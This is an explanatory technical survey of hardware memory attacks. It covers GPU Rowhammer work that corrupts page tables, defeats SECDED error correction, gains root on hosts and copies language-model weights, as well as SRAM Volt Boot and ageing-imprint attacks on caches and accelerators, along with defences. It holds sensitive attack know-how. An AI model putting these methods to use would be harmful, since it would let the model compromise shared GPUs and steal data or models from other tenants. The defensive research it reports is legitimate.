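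GPUs cope with slow memory by keeping many requests in progress at once. If many threads hammer together, the main limit is the DRAM, which needs about 47 nanoseconds between activations in the same bank. This allows about 680,000 activations between refreshes. Attackers can also work out the secret mapping of addresses to banks and rows by timing pairs of requests, which take longer if they need different rows of the same bank.

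### From eight flips to sixteen vulnerable cards

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and found eight bit flips in four banks. According to Hu and colleagues, the search took about 30 hours. The card has 384 banks, so if the others are similar, this method can flip fewer than 800 cells in the whole memory.

A single bit flip cut the accuracy of an image classifier stored on the attacked GPU from 80% to 0.1%, Tom's Hardware reports. The damage depends on hitting the top exponent bit of a weight, which is one bit in sixteen for FP16, so most flippable cells are useless unless the attacker can influence where the weights are stored.

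Hu and colleagues ran the GPUHammer code on their own A6000 and got 11 bit flips in four banks, all from 0 to 1. Their improved method produced 379 flips in the same banks, and 347 of these were from 0 to 1, the more harmful direction for floating-point weights.

The improvement came mainly from hammering the victim row from both sides and timing the activations so that TRR was less likely to detect them. Hammering from both sides had not worked at first, apparently because it gave TRR twice as many chances to detect an aggressor. The memory layout was also confusing because rows with consecutive addresses are often not physical neighbours in GDDR6. Some victims were up to 15 addresses away from the row that disturbed them.

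The GPUHammer result came from a single card, which might have been unusually weak. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and found flips in 16 of them. The density ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte and averaged 1,032. In most cards, the median vulnerable cell flipped after about 11,000 activations, similar to the number for the weakest DDR4 chips.

### How one flip opens the whole memory

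The 2026 attacks target page tables instead of weights. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. Each program has its own table and cannot reach pages that are not in it. NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in the same DRAM as weights and other data, so Rowhammer can change the tables too.

If bit 30 of the physical address in a page table entry flips, the entry points to a location 1 GiB away. Most such flips are useless to an attacker, but the attacker can arrange for the new location to contain another of their own page tables. They can then edit that table like ordinary data and map any page of GPU memory into their own program. Each entry also has a field that selects between the GPU's memory and the host computer's, which may give the attacker access to the host.

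About 9.2% of the bit flips that Hu and colleagues found were usable in the attack. The others were either in the wrong part of a page table entry or too close to their aggressor rows to be used, because the GPU keeps page tables and user data in separate blocks. Once the team had a usable flip, the attack took an average of 63 seconds to reach the host's memory.

*GeForge* (Wan, 2026) reports a similar attack that needs only one bit flip and corrupts a page directory, the level above the page tables. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that GeForge caused 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card. Both GDDRHammer and GeForge can reach the host's memory only if the host's input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is off. The IOMMU restricts which parts of that memory a device may access, but many Linux systems leave it disabled.

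Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, got around this protection. The GPU may write to some of its driver's data on the host, and the driver trusts that data. By corrupting it, they made the driver write outside its own memory and gained root access, or full control of the computer. The IOMMU did not stop them because the GPU wrote only where it was allowed to.

They also attacked other programs that were taking turns on the same GPU:

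- They stole secret keys from programs using cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.
- They copied a large language model's weights out of GPU memory.
- They changed one branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that multiplies matrices, and reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

This weight theft goes well beyond DeepSteal, because an attacker who controls a page table can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from bit flips. The third attack also evades the checksums and bit-search defences discussed earlier, because it corrupts the program, not the weights.

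GPUBreach assumes that error correction is off. This was realistic, as Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. The attack does not cover GPUs that use hardware partitioning, a feature found mainly on server cards with HBM.

### GPUThor and the jump in bit flips

Even after these improvements, GPUs had far fewer bit flips than the most vulnerable computer memory. Blacksmith, a strong attack on DDR4, causes up to 550,000 flips per gigabyte. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) traces much of the difference to how earlier GPU attacks divided their activations. These attacks activated aggressor and decoy rows about equally often, so most activations went to decoys.

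CPU attacks activate the aggressors more often than the decoys. Repeating a request does not achieve this on a GPU, because the memory controller may merge the repeats. Lin and colleagues worked out which requests it merges. They also found that the memory applies TRR much less often than earlier attacks had assumed, which gave them more freedom in arranging the activations.

Rowhammer tests on four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, run with error correction off, hammered four banks on each card for 24 hours per bank. The tests produced from about 72,000 flips per gigabyte on the A4000 to 377,000 on the A5000. In its most productive test, the A5000 had about one new flip per second.

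On the same cards, GPUThor caused from 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 to 2,602 times as many on the A6000. The paper's headline figure of 23,500 times compares an A5000 with an A6000. Gaining control through page-table corruption on the A6000 took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's, including the search for a usable flip.

A card's activation threshold was a poor guide to its overall vulnerability. The A5000 had the most flips but the highest threshold, at 15,800 activations, compared with 12,300 for the A6000. The GDDRHammer tests showed that cards of the same model also differ widely, so these results do not establish that every A5000 is more vulnerable than every A6000.

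### How SECDED works and when it fails

Workstation cards like these offer SECDED, an error-correcting code that repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two. Lin and colleagues concluded from how errors appeared on the A6000 that each word contains 16 bytes (128 bits) of data and one byte of check bits.

Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When the GPU reads the word, it calculates the check bits again and compares them with the stored ones. The pattern of mismatches determines what happens next:

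| Wrong bits in one word | What the mismatches indicate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The position of the wrong bit | The GPU repairs it |
| 2 | An error that fits no single position | The GPU reports an uncorrectable error |
| 3 | Often, one wrong bit at some other position | The GPU flips that bit too and reports a successful repair |

The last case is called silent data corruption. The program receives a word with four wrong bits and no warning.

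NVIDIA has not published its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred it from its behaviour. If the layout they inferred is right, the code uses eight check bits for every 128 bits of data. Correcting every single-bit error and detecting every double-bit error would take nine, so some double flips must be indistinguishable from single ones.

The protection depends on flips being rare enough that two seldom fall in the same word. If flips land independently, the average number per word is

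*m* = number of flips ÷ number of words,

and, when *m* is small,

words with two flips ≈ number of words × *m*² ÷ 2

words with three flips ≈ number of words × *m*³ ÷ 6.

The four banks tested on the A5000 hold 256 MiB, or about 16.8 million words. With about 94,400 flips, *m* is 0.0056. The formulas predict about 265 words with two flips and 0.5 with three. Lin and colleagues counted 306 and 2. The same calculation works reasonably well for the other cards:

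| Card | Flips in four banks | Double flips predicted | Double flips counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 265 | 306 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 |

All four counts are slightly above the prediction. One likely reason is that flips are spread unevenly, and areas with more flips produce more double flips by chance. The worst A5000 bank had 31,797 flips, compared with an average of 23,597. But chance alone would produce nearly as many double flips as were observed.

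In the formula, the expected number of double flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so double flips are very rare when there are few flips. This is why error correction looked adequate in 2025. GPUHammer's eight flips in four banks of an A6000 imply about a one-in-a-million chance of a double flip, and even GDDRHammer's 379 flips would produce one in only about 1 in 500 such tests. GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer on this type of card, which multiplied the expected number of double flips by about 50 million.

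### Attacks with error correction on

These counts of double and triple flips come from tests without error correction. Lin and colleagues could turn it on only for the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not allow it. With error correction on, the A6000 had 94 uncorrectable errors and one case of silent corruption across four banks.

Error correction still blocks nearly all attempts to sabotage a model by quietly corrupting its weights. Without error correction, the same number of banks produced more than 57,000 flips, any of which could land in a weight. With error correction, only one error passed as a successful repair. To use it, an attacker would have to get the right weights into that word, and would then change up to four bits in a block of eight FP16 weights.

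Error correction offers much less protection against crashes, and in a sense causes them, because an uncorrectable error on these cards stops every program on the GPU until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues caused about one such error per hour on the A6000 and estimated that the A5000 would have one every 20 minutes. Using a published average of 0.3 hours to restore a cloud machine, they calculated that an attacker could keep an A6000 out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

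Repeated errors can also make a card look defective. After an uncorrectable error, the GPU replaces the affected row with a spare at the next reset, but each bank has only eight spares. The ninth error in a bank sets a flag that makes the card eligible for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy. The A6000 reached this point within 18 hours.

Lin and colleagues also found two ways to gain root access with error correction on. The first used the silent triple flip to corrupt a page table entry. The GPU treated the entry as repaired, so they could continue the attack as in GPUBreach, even with the IOMMU enabled.

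The second version used double flips, which the A6000 detects as uncorrectable errors. Detection should have stopped the attack, but programs keep running for up to 10 milliseconds afterward and can use the corrupted data. That was long enough to change the attacker's privileges on the host. This version works only with the IOMMU off and assumes that the attacker has learned a particular address in the host's memory through another side channel. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 were in positions suitable for the attack.

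Finding usable errors took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access on all four cards with error correction enabled, but the researchers demonstrated this only on the A6000.

Error correction can also help the attacker find weak cells. The GPU counts the errors it corrects, and ordinary users can read the counter. A program also takes measurably longer if the GPU corrects an error while the program is running, a delay similar to the one that RAMBleed exploited. Lin and colleagues found that flips in GDDR6 depend on the data in nearby rows and suggested that this could leak those data, but they did not try to do this.

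### NVIDIA's advice and the cost of error correction

After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised customers to enable error correction. It said the risk varied with the "DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings", according to The Hacker News (2025). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* explains that cards from the newer Hopper and Blackwell generations automatically use error correction inside the DRAM chips if the chips have it. On other cards, the owner may have to enable the GPU's own error correction.

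This was reasonable advice at the time, since error correction stopped every GPU attack known before GPUThor. But the check bits take up 6.25% of the memory, which is 3 GB on an A6000. Hu and colleagues also cite measurements of a 3 to 10% slowdown and up to 12% less memory bandwidth with error correction on. For a GPU running a language model, less memory may mean a smaller model or fewer users at once, so a cloud provider has some reason to leave error correction off.

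Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026, and NVIDIA updated its guidance that August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), an organisation that shares computing power among research institutions, NVIDIA still recommends error correction but no longer considers it sufficient. It also advises owners to enable the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. It suggests its data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone does not fix the problem.

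The IOMMU would block the double-flip attack on the host, but not the triple-flip attack. It also does not protect other programs' data inside the GPU. Keeping untrusted users off the same card protects other tenants, but someone allowed to run programs on the card could still try to take over its host.

Monitoring also has gaps. A silent triple flip does not cause the GPU to replace the damaged row, and Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors mostly stops increasing once it reaches a few thousand. An administrator should still see a sharp rise before then, because an attacker would normally cause many single-bit errors while looking for a useful double or triple flip.

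Lin and colleagues recommend stronger error correction, or DRAM defences such as refresh management and per-row activation counting. The DRAM defences could prevent bit flips, but they need suitable hardware and may slow the GPU. Refresh management can also leak information, and *Not so Refreshing* demonstrates side-channel attacks on GPUs that exploit it in GDDR memory.

### Cards without flips, and what is known about HBM

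The published flips in NVIDIA GPU memory come from Ampere cards with GDDR6. Several other cards have resisted the same methods:

| Memory or card | Result | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 6000 Ada | No flips on eight cards in GDDRHammer | The attack was developed on the older A6000 |
| L4, an Ada card with GDDR6 | No flips in GPUThor | The test used patterns that worked on Ampere cards |
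| A10, an Ampere card | No flips in GPUThor | Its TRR may differ from that of the vulnerable cards |
| A30, an Ampere server card with HBM2 | No flips in GPUThor | HBM2 chips have flipped in laboratory tests |

A card's generation and memory type are not enough to judge whether it is vulnerable. GPUThor failed on the A10, which has the same GA102 processor design as three of the four cards on which the attack succeeded and, according to OSG, also uses GDDR6. Lin and colleagues suggest that the resistant cards may have a different form of TRR, which a more sophisticated pattern could defeat, or may not be vulnerable at all. Their tests cannot distinguish between these explanations, and covered only 1 GB of memory on each card.

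A GPU that seems almost immune to Rowhammer may still be vulnerable. GPUHammer found only two bit flips per bank on the A6000, but a better hammering pattern later caused more than 14,000 per bank on a card of the same model. According to GPUBreach, NVIDIA's notice on GPUHammer suggested that Ada, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs might also be affected.

The best evidence on HBM comes from tests of chips outside GPUs. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (2024), Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues tested six HBM2 chips on FPGA boards, which let them control the memory commands directly. Both Rowhammer and RowPress caused bit flips. Vulnerability varied between chips and between the channels of a single stack, and rows at the end and in the middle of a bank were more resistant than others. They also found that one chip has an undocumented defence that tracks frequently activated rows.

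HBM2 cells are therefore vulnerable to read disturbance, but nobody appears to have shown that a program running on a GPU can exploit it. Such a program has to work through the GPU's caches and memory controller, with refresh and TRR active. The GPUThor patterns caused no flips on the A30 under those conditions, but other patterns might.

The same distinction applies to the A100, a server GPU widely used to train neural networks. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says the GPUThor patterns caused no flips on cards with HBM2e, the memory in the 80 GB A100. The article also cites a report that the attack could still gain root access on an A100. Lin and colleagues note that the A100's error correction is also SECDED, so a triple flip could get past it, but they do not show that anyone can cause one there. If an attacker could cause only double flips, the A100 would limit the damage better than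 the A6000, because it can stop just the affected program instead of every program on the GPU.

There appear to be no published read-disturbance measurements of HBM3 or successful Rowhammer attacks on it. The Next Web reports that the GPUThor researchers found no flips on GDDR7 either, but the GPUThor paper lists no cards with that memory. HBM3 and GDDR7 support error correction inside the DRAM chip. Hu and colleagues report that HBM3's error correction uses 32 check bits for each 272 bits of data, proportionally almost twice as many as on the A6000. This correction should make flips harder to cause and observe, but similar protection in DDR5 did not stop Phoenix, a 2026 attack on computer memory.

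## Keeping SRAM contents alive through a power cycle

SRAM loses its contents much faster than DRAM when the power goes off, so security engineers came to treat it as a safe place for secrets. Some defences against cold boot attacks keep encryption keys only in a processor's caches or registers. Communications of the ACM's *Technical Perspective* notes that the memory encryption built into Intel and AMD processors relies on the same assumption. An attacker can preserve the SRAM's contents by keeping it powered while the rest of the chip restarts.

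### How quickly an SRAM cell loses its bit

An SRAM cell has no capacitor, only the small capacitance of its transistors and wires. After a power cut, the high-voltage side of the cell drains through three of its transistors. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate how long the bit lasts as

remanence time ≈ capacitance × voltage drop ÷ leakage current,

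where the voltage drop is how far the high side can fall before the bit is lost. As in DRAM, cooling reduces the leakage and extends the time.

When the power returns, a drained cell settles into a state determined by slight mismatches between its transistors. Most cells start with the same value every time, but the value differs between neighbouring cells, and about half of them start as 1. About half of the lost bits therefore match the original data by chance, and decayed SRAM does not drift towards long blocks of 0s or 1s. An attacker who records the power-on pattern can identify some of the bits that survived, because a recovered bit that differs from its cell's usual power-on value is probably original data.

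Hoque and colleagues stored a picture in 2 KB of a Texas Instruments microcontroller's SRAM and cut the power for longer and longer periods. At room temperature, the picture began to degrade after about 14 milliseconds and was gone after 45. At −25 °C, it was still almost perfect after 600 milliseconds, which is long enough for a quick restart.

Older chips can hold data for longer. *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (Skorobogatov, 2002) tested eight stand-alone SRAM chips made between 1987 and 2000. At 24 °C, with the supply pin grounded, they retained data for between 12 milliseconds and 3.5 seconds. Leaving the pin unconnected extended the longest time to 13 seconds, because the charge had fewer ways out. *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory* (Skorobogatov, 2018) later tested microcontrollers and found that half the cells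 in some chips still held their data after seconds or minutes at −30 °C.

These differences mostly follow the leakage current. The chip that kept its data longest in Skorobogatov's 2002 tests drew 1 nanoampere on standby, while the one that lost it soonest drew 1,697. Hoque and colleagues compared three chips from one manufacturer and found that data lasted longest in the 250-nanometre chip and shortest in the 90-nanometre one, which they attribute to higher leakage in smaller transistors. But chips with smaller transistors don't always lose data sooner. One chip in the 2002 tests had smaller transistors than an older chip from the same maker, yet kept its data two to three times as long.

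Data in newer on-chip memory has so far been much harder to preserve by cooling. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann found that data in two 65-nanometre test chips decayed completely within about 2 milliseconds (*On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*). Mahmod and Hicks (2025) kept a Raspberry Pi 4 at −40 °C for an hour in a cold chamber, then cut its power for a few milliseconds (*SRAM Has No Chill*). Afterwards, about half the bits in its data caches were wrong and roughly 90% of the cache contents matched the usual power-on pattern, so essentially no data had survived. Mahmod and Hicks cite earlier work in which some SRAM data lasted a few milliseconds below −110 °C, but most devices cannot operate near that temperature.

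### The voltage a cell needs to keep its bit

An SRAM cell can hold its bit at a supply voltage well below normal. The lower limit is the retention voltage, where the hold margin, which is the noise margin of an idle cell, falls to zero. Below that voltage, the cell's inverters amplify too weakly to keep both states stable. The cell then settles into the state its transistors are biased toward, and the bit survives only if that was the stored value.

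Chips run well above the retention voltage because a working cell must withstand reads, accept writes and respond quickly, while an idle cell needs only enough margin to hold its bit. The higher voltage also provides a reserve for weak cells and electrical noise.

The linear approximation from London gives a rough idea of the difference. With k equal to one half and Drapatz's hold margin of 0.468 volts at a supply of 1.2 volts,

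0.468 ≈ ½ × (1.2 − retention voltage),

so the retention voltage is about 0.26 volts, or little more than a fifth of the normal supply.

That estimate is for a typical cell, but the weakest cell in an array determines how far the supply voltage can fall without errors. In *Error-Tolerant SRAM Design for Ultra-Low Power Standby Operation*, Qin, Kumar and colleagues report that the weakest cell in a 90-nanometre memory, which would normally idle at 1 volt, needed 0.55 volts to keep its data. They reduced this to 0.22 volts by redesigning the cell. In *A Timing Yield Model for SRAM Cells in Sub/Near-threshold Voltages* (2022), simulations of a 28-nanometre memory produced no hold failures between 0.2 and 0.6 volts, at temperatures from −75 to 125 °C. A simulation can miss the rare weak cells in an array of many megabytes, so a real chip may need more than 0.2 volts.

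Engineers use this gap to save energy by lowering the supply voltage of idle memory. An attacker also has some room for error, because the voltage can dip by several hundred millivolts without destroying the data.

### How Volt Boot works

Modern processors have several power domains, groups of circuits that each have their own supply. Separate supplies let the chip turn off or slow down parts that are not in use and limit electrical noise between parts. A power management chip on the circuit board usually provides the different voltages. The supply lines also connect to capacitors on the board, which smooth out sudden changes in demand. Someone with physical access to the board can often reach these lines without opening the processor's package.

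Mahmod and Hicks first published Volt Boot, an attack based on this arrangement, in 2022. The attacker uses an external source to maintain the voltage on the line that feeds the target memory, then cuts the device's main power. The processor stops, but the SRAM cells stay above their retention voltage and keep their bits. When the main power returns, the device starts the attacker's software, which copies the old contents of the memory.

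The attack does not depend on temperature or on how fast the cells leak. The data is most at risk when the power is cut, particularly if the memory shares a supply line with the processor cores. For a few microseconds, the cores draw their current from the external source and may pull the voltage down. If it falls below the retention voltage of the weakest cells, those cells lose their data. On the Raspberry Pi 4, the line carried 400 to 600 milliamperes during normal work and only 8 milliamperes once the cores had stopped. The memory could then hold its contents indefinitely.

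### What survived on the three test devices

Mahmod and Hicks tested a Raspberry Pi 3, a Raspberry Pi 4 and a development board with NXP's i.MX535 multimedia processor, all of which have Arm cores. The memories included level-1 caches, which are small and belong to a single core, and larger level-2 caches, which the cores share. They also tested vector registers, which hold numbers during calculations, and the NXP chip's internal RAM, a block of SRAM that software can address directly.

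| Memory | Device | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 caches, with one program and no operating system | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | Everything |
| Level-1 data cache under Linux, data filling up to half the cache | Raspberry Pi 4 | 99.85 to 100% |
| Level-1 data cache under Linux, data as large as the cache | Raspberry Pi 4 | 86 to 92% |
| Vector registers | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | Everything |
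| Level-2 cache | Raspberry Pi 3 and 4 | Nothing |
| Internal RAM, 128 KB | NXP i.MX535 | 97.3% of bits |

The paper's figure of 100% accuracy refers to memory that no other software has disturbed. The losses in the table came from software, not from failing cells. Under Linux, other programs had pushed some of the test data out of the cache before the power cut. On the NXP chip, the built-in start-up code used about 5% of the internal RAM as working space before the attacker could read it. This is consistent with an error rate of 2.7%, since about half of the overwritten bits would match the old ones by chance.

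The failure to recover the level-2 cache's contents is the most informative one for accelerators, because this cache was the largest memory on the Raspberry Pi boards. On the Raspberry Pi 4 it holds 1 MB, about three times as much as all the level-1 caches together. On both boards, the processor has a video core that shares this cache, runs first at start-up and overwrites the old contents. Keeping the cells powered therefore does not help an attacker if start-up code overwrites them before the attacker can read them.

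Volt Boot also requires physical access, a power supply line the attacker can reach, and a way to read the memory after the restart. Mahmod and Hicks started the Raspberry Pi boards from USB storage and read the NXP chip through its debugging port. They excluded devices that manufacturers had permanently locked against new software. Many household devices are less protected. Nino and colleagues list Volt Boot among the threats from a guest or landlord who has time alone with smart-home equipment.

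### Clearing the memory before an attacker can read it

Erasing secrets during shutdown doesn't protect against a Volt Boot attack, because a sudden power cut stops the processor before it can run the erasing code. The same is true of a DRAM cold boot attack. SRAM would normally lose its data soon after the power cut anyway, but in a Volt Boot attack it keeps the data.

A more reliable approach is to have hardware overwrite the SRAM at every start-up, before any replaceable software runs. Many chips already contain self-test circuits that can write to the whole memory, and Mahmod and Hicks suggest using these. They found such resets were uncommon. Large memories take time to clear, and some security features use the power-on pattern to identify a chip or generate random numbers. Some Arm processors offer a hardware reset for the level-2 cache but not for level 1.

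The time needed to clear the memory should matter less on an accelerator with wide memory connections. A circuit that writes 64 bytes per clock cycle at 1 gigahertz would clear 50 MB in about 0.8 milliseconds. Chips that need their power-on pattern could read it from a small reserved area and clear the rest.

Processors commonly invalidate their caches at start-up, so the hardware ignores the old entries, but the bits stay in the cells and special diagnostic instructions can still read them. Another option is to switch off the SRAM's power inside the chip during a reset, so that an external source cannot keep the memory powered. This needs extra hardware, so it cannot protect chips already in use.

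Mahmod and Hicks rule out merging the power domains because of the cost in performance and energy. They consider two ways of blocking access more practical:

- **Authenticated start-up.** The device runs only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, so the attacker cannot start a copying program. Some simple devices lack this check because it complicates updates, and it does not help if a debugging port still gives access to the memory.
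- **Hardware isolation.** Arm's TrustZone can mark an area of memory as secure and block ordinary software from reading it. Changing the marking erases the contents. *The Art of SRAM Security*, a dissertation that covers Volt Boot, confirms that the attack fails against this kind of protection and turns instead to traces that ageing leaves in the cells.

Han, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Ultra-fast data sanitization of SRAM by back-biasing*, simulated a way to erase SRAM by applying a voltage to the silicon beneath the transistors, which forces every cell to the same value. In the simulations, this took less than 5 nanoseconds, even at −100 °C. They designed the method against cold boot attacks and did not build a chip. It could also work against Volt Boot, because the memory still has power after the main supply fails, but a detector would have to sense that failure and trigger the erasure.

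A cheaper defense, from Skorobogatov's 2018 experiments, is to apply a 5-microsecond negative voltage pulse to the supply line. This wiped the SRAM of every microcontroller he tested, even at low temperatures. It would be harder to use against Volt Boot, because the attacker's own power source would be holding the same line at its normal voltage.

### What would have to be true of an accelerator

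There appears to be no published Volt Boot attack on a neural network accelerator. The nearest case is DeepFreeze, in which Won and colleagues stole models by cold booting the DRAM of an accelerator's host computer. An accelerator's SRAM cells should hold their bits just as a processor's do, so the attacker's success depends on the rest of the design:

- The attacker must be able to keep the SRAM's supply up from outside while the rest of the chip restarts. This fails if the chip generates the memory's voltage internally or disconnects the memory during a reset.
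- The external source must cope with the power cut. A GPU that draws 500 watts at about 1 volt takes 500 amperes, around a thousand times the current on the Raspberry Pi's line. If its SRAM shares a supply with the arithmetic units, preventing a deep voltage dip would be very difficult.
- The secret must be in SRAM, unencrypted, when the power goes off.
- The accelerator's firmware must leave the contents alone at start-up. Designers who protect SRAM with error-correcting codes have a reason to overwrite it, as computers do with error-correcting DRAM.
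- The attacker must be able to run software that reads the on-chip memory, or have a debugging port that does. An accelerator that accepts only signed firmware and offers no command for reading its buffers would block this.

Small accelerators on the same chip as ordinary Arm cores are the most plausible targets, because they resemble the tested devices and draw little current. A separate edge accelerator could also be a target if the host can read its memory. Semiconductor Engineering's *SRAM Security Concerns Grow* warns that building AI processors from several smaller chips, or chiplets, may make their memory easier to isolate. The article raises this as a general packaging concern and reports no tests of an accelerator's supply lines.

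Even a perfect attack can recover only what the SRAM contains at that moment. Suppose an accelerator has 50 MB of SRAM and runs a language model with 7 billion 8-bit weights, which take up 7 GB. If the SRAM held nothing but weights, one snapshot would contain

50 MB ÷ 7,000 MB ≈ 0.7% of the model.

The real share would be smaller, because activations also need space. To copy the whole model, the attacker would need at least 140 snapshots, each taken when a different part of the model was on the chip. If the model passed through the chip in 140 equal parts and the attacker could not control the timing, collecting every part would take about 770 attempts on average. The device would also have to restart and reload the model each time.

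An 8-bit ResNet-18 has only 11 million weights, which take up about 11 MB, so the whole model fits. If the accelerator keeps the weights on chip between runs, as the Edge TPU does with models that fit in its 8 MB, the attacker can cut the power at almost any time and get the complete model in one snapshot. Start-up code might still damage the copy. If it overwrote 5% of the memory, as on the NXP chip, 2.5 MB would be lost, which could include anywhere from none to nearly a quarter of the weights, depending on where they were stored. The attacker would then have to retrain any missing weights, much as DeepSteal filled in weights it had not recovered.

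A snapshot from a large model can still be valuable because the activations may reveal part of a user's input and the SRAM may contain an encryption key. Accelerators that encrypt weights in external memory must decrypt them on the chip, so the key has to be there while the model runs. If the same key protects the model file in permanent storage, an attacker who recovers those few bytes from SRAM can decrypt all 7 GB. If the device creates a new key each time it starts, the attacker also needs the encrypted contents of the DRAM to survive the restart.

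## Data that ageing imprints on SRAM cells

An SRAM cell that holds the same bit for a long time wears unevenly, and this changes the value it takes when the power comes on. The wear outlasts erasure and power cuts, so an attacker may be able to recover a bit after the device has deleted it. Volt Boot cannot recover deleted bits, because it preserves only what is in the cells when the power fails.

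### The race at power-on

When the supply voltage starts to rise, both sides of the cell are at ground, and each pull-up transistor begins to charge its own side. The side that rises faster switches off the opposite pull-up transistor, and the cell settles into one of its two states. Slight mismatches between the cell's transistors determine which side rises faster.

Mahmod and Hicks (2024) found in *UnTrustZone* that about 90% of the cells in one microcontroller started with the same value every time. The other 10%, which they call weak cells, sometimes started as 0 and sometimes as 1.

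### How a held bit wears down one side

While a cell holds its bit, one pull-up transistor stays on and the other stays off. The one that is on undergoes bias temperature instability (BTI). The electric field across the thin insulator under its gate breaks chemical bonds and traps charge there, which raises the threshold voltage and slows the transistor. Pull-down transistors age in a similar way, but usually less.

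The worn transistor is at a disadvantage the next time the cell powers on, so a cell that has held a 1 becomes more likely to start as 0. To recover the data, an attacker reads the power-on values and inverts them. Ageing strengthens the bias of a cell that already tended to start as the opposite of the held bit, but if the cell tended to start as the held bit, ageing has to overcome the original transistor mismatch before the power-on value changes.

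Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, give the usual formula for a transistor under constant stress:

threshold shift = B × V^Γ × e^(−E/kT) × tⁿ

Here V is the gate voltage, T the absolute temperature, t the time under stress and k Boltzmann's constant. B, Γ and E depend on the manufacturing process, and n is about 0.17.

Because n is so small, most of the shift comes early. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (Sarmadi, Surabhi and colleagues, 2026) puts the shift at 50 millivolts after about ten years. By the power law, half of that would appear within 10 × 0.5^(1/0.17) years, or about two months. The ten-year shift is close to the 40-millivolt spread that Drapatz reports for a 65-nanometre process, so ageing can outweigh the original mismatch in many cells but not in all.

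The small exponent also makes ageing easy to accelerate. If a higher voltage doubles the shift for the same stress time, the transistor reaches any given level of wear about 59 times sooner (2^(1/0.17)). Mahmod and Hicks estimate that they sped up imprinting more than 100 million times. According to the formula, a 100-million-fold speed-up requires a shift only about 23 times as large for the same stress time.

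Heat alone has a much smaller effect. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017), 48 hours at 80 °C aged a microcontroller as much as 22 days of normal use, and only a small fraction of its cells were sensitive. Ageing under normal conditions is slower still. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) followed 16 Arduino boards for two years. The number of cells that differed from their original power-on value rose by 19.3%, less than accelerated tests had suggested.

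When the stress ends, some of the trapped charge escapes and the threshold partly recovers, but the imprint lasts long enough for an attacker to use. Stephen Vellankanni (2026), in *Aging-Induced Data Imprinting in SRAM Arrays*, tested chips from several manufacturers and found that imprinted patterns could stay visible for months at room temperature.

### Boot-state statistics

In *Challenging On-Chip SRAM Security with Boot-State Statistics* (2017), McMahan, Cui and colleagues measured how much an imprint reveals without raising the voltage. They used three Texas Instruments microcontrollers made in a 130-nanometre process. They read the power-on state of 2,048 cells on each chip 1,000 times, wrote the same secret about 100,000 times while the chip was warm, and then took another 1,000 readings.

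Only weak cells carried useful information. For each position, the researchers added up the changes on the three chips and guessed the bit only if the total was large enough. They guessed 27.3% of the secret's bits correctly and 3.78% incorrectly, so about 88% of their guesses were right. One method can reconstruct an RSA key from 27% of its bits if those bits are certain, and McMahan and colleagues cite others that work when some of the bits may be wrong.

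Repeated readings matter because a small amount of wear may change how often a cell starts as 1 without changing its usual value. If a cell starts as 1 with probability p, the typical error in estimating p from N readings is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N).

If an SRAM cell powers up as 1 half the time, an estimate of that rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points after 51 readings of its power-up state and 1.6 points after 1,000. A single reading cannot reveal a shift from 50% to 60%.

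A record of the cell's earlier state helps because it separates wear from the original mismatch. McMahan and colleagues calculated that the later readings alone provide at most 0.064 bits of information per cell, and that adding the earlier readings raises this limit to 0.129 bits.

### UnTrustZone: imprinting on demand

Mahmod and Hicks deliberately aged a device while the secret was in its memory. They targeted memory protected by Arm's TrustZone, which defeats Volt Boot by erasing the data but, as *The Art of SRAM Security* explains, does not remove the effects of ageing.

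The attacker needs physical access to the device. As in Volt Boot, they connect an external power source to the line that supplies the SRAM, but they raise the voltage instead of maintaining it. The processor freezes with the secret in place, and the device stays at 85 °C for hours or days. On the microcontrollers, the attacker then erased the whole chip, which unlocked its debugging port, and read the power-on state 51 times. They took the majority value for each cell and inverted it.

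| Data | Device | Time under stress | Correct bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure memory containing an AES key | Microchip SAML11 | 16 hours | 97.2% |
| Firmware | NXP LPC55S69 | 24 hours | 87 to 89% per chip, 95.8% from three chips |
| Instruction cache | Raspberry Pi 3 | 120 hours | 79.2% |
| AES key in a cache | Raspberry Pi 4 | 120 hours | 93.2% |
| Level-1 caches of all four cores | Raspberry Pi 4 | 168 hours | About 95% |

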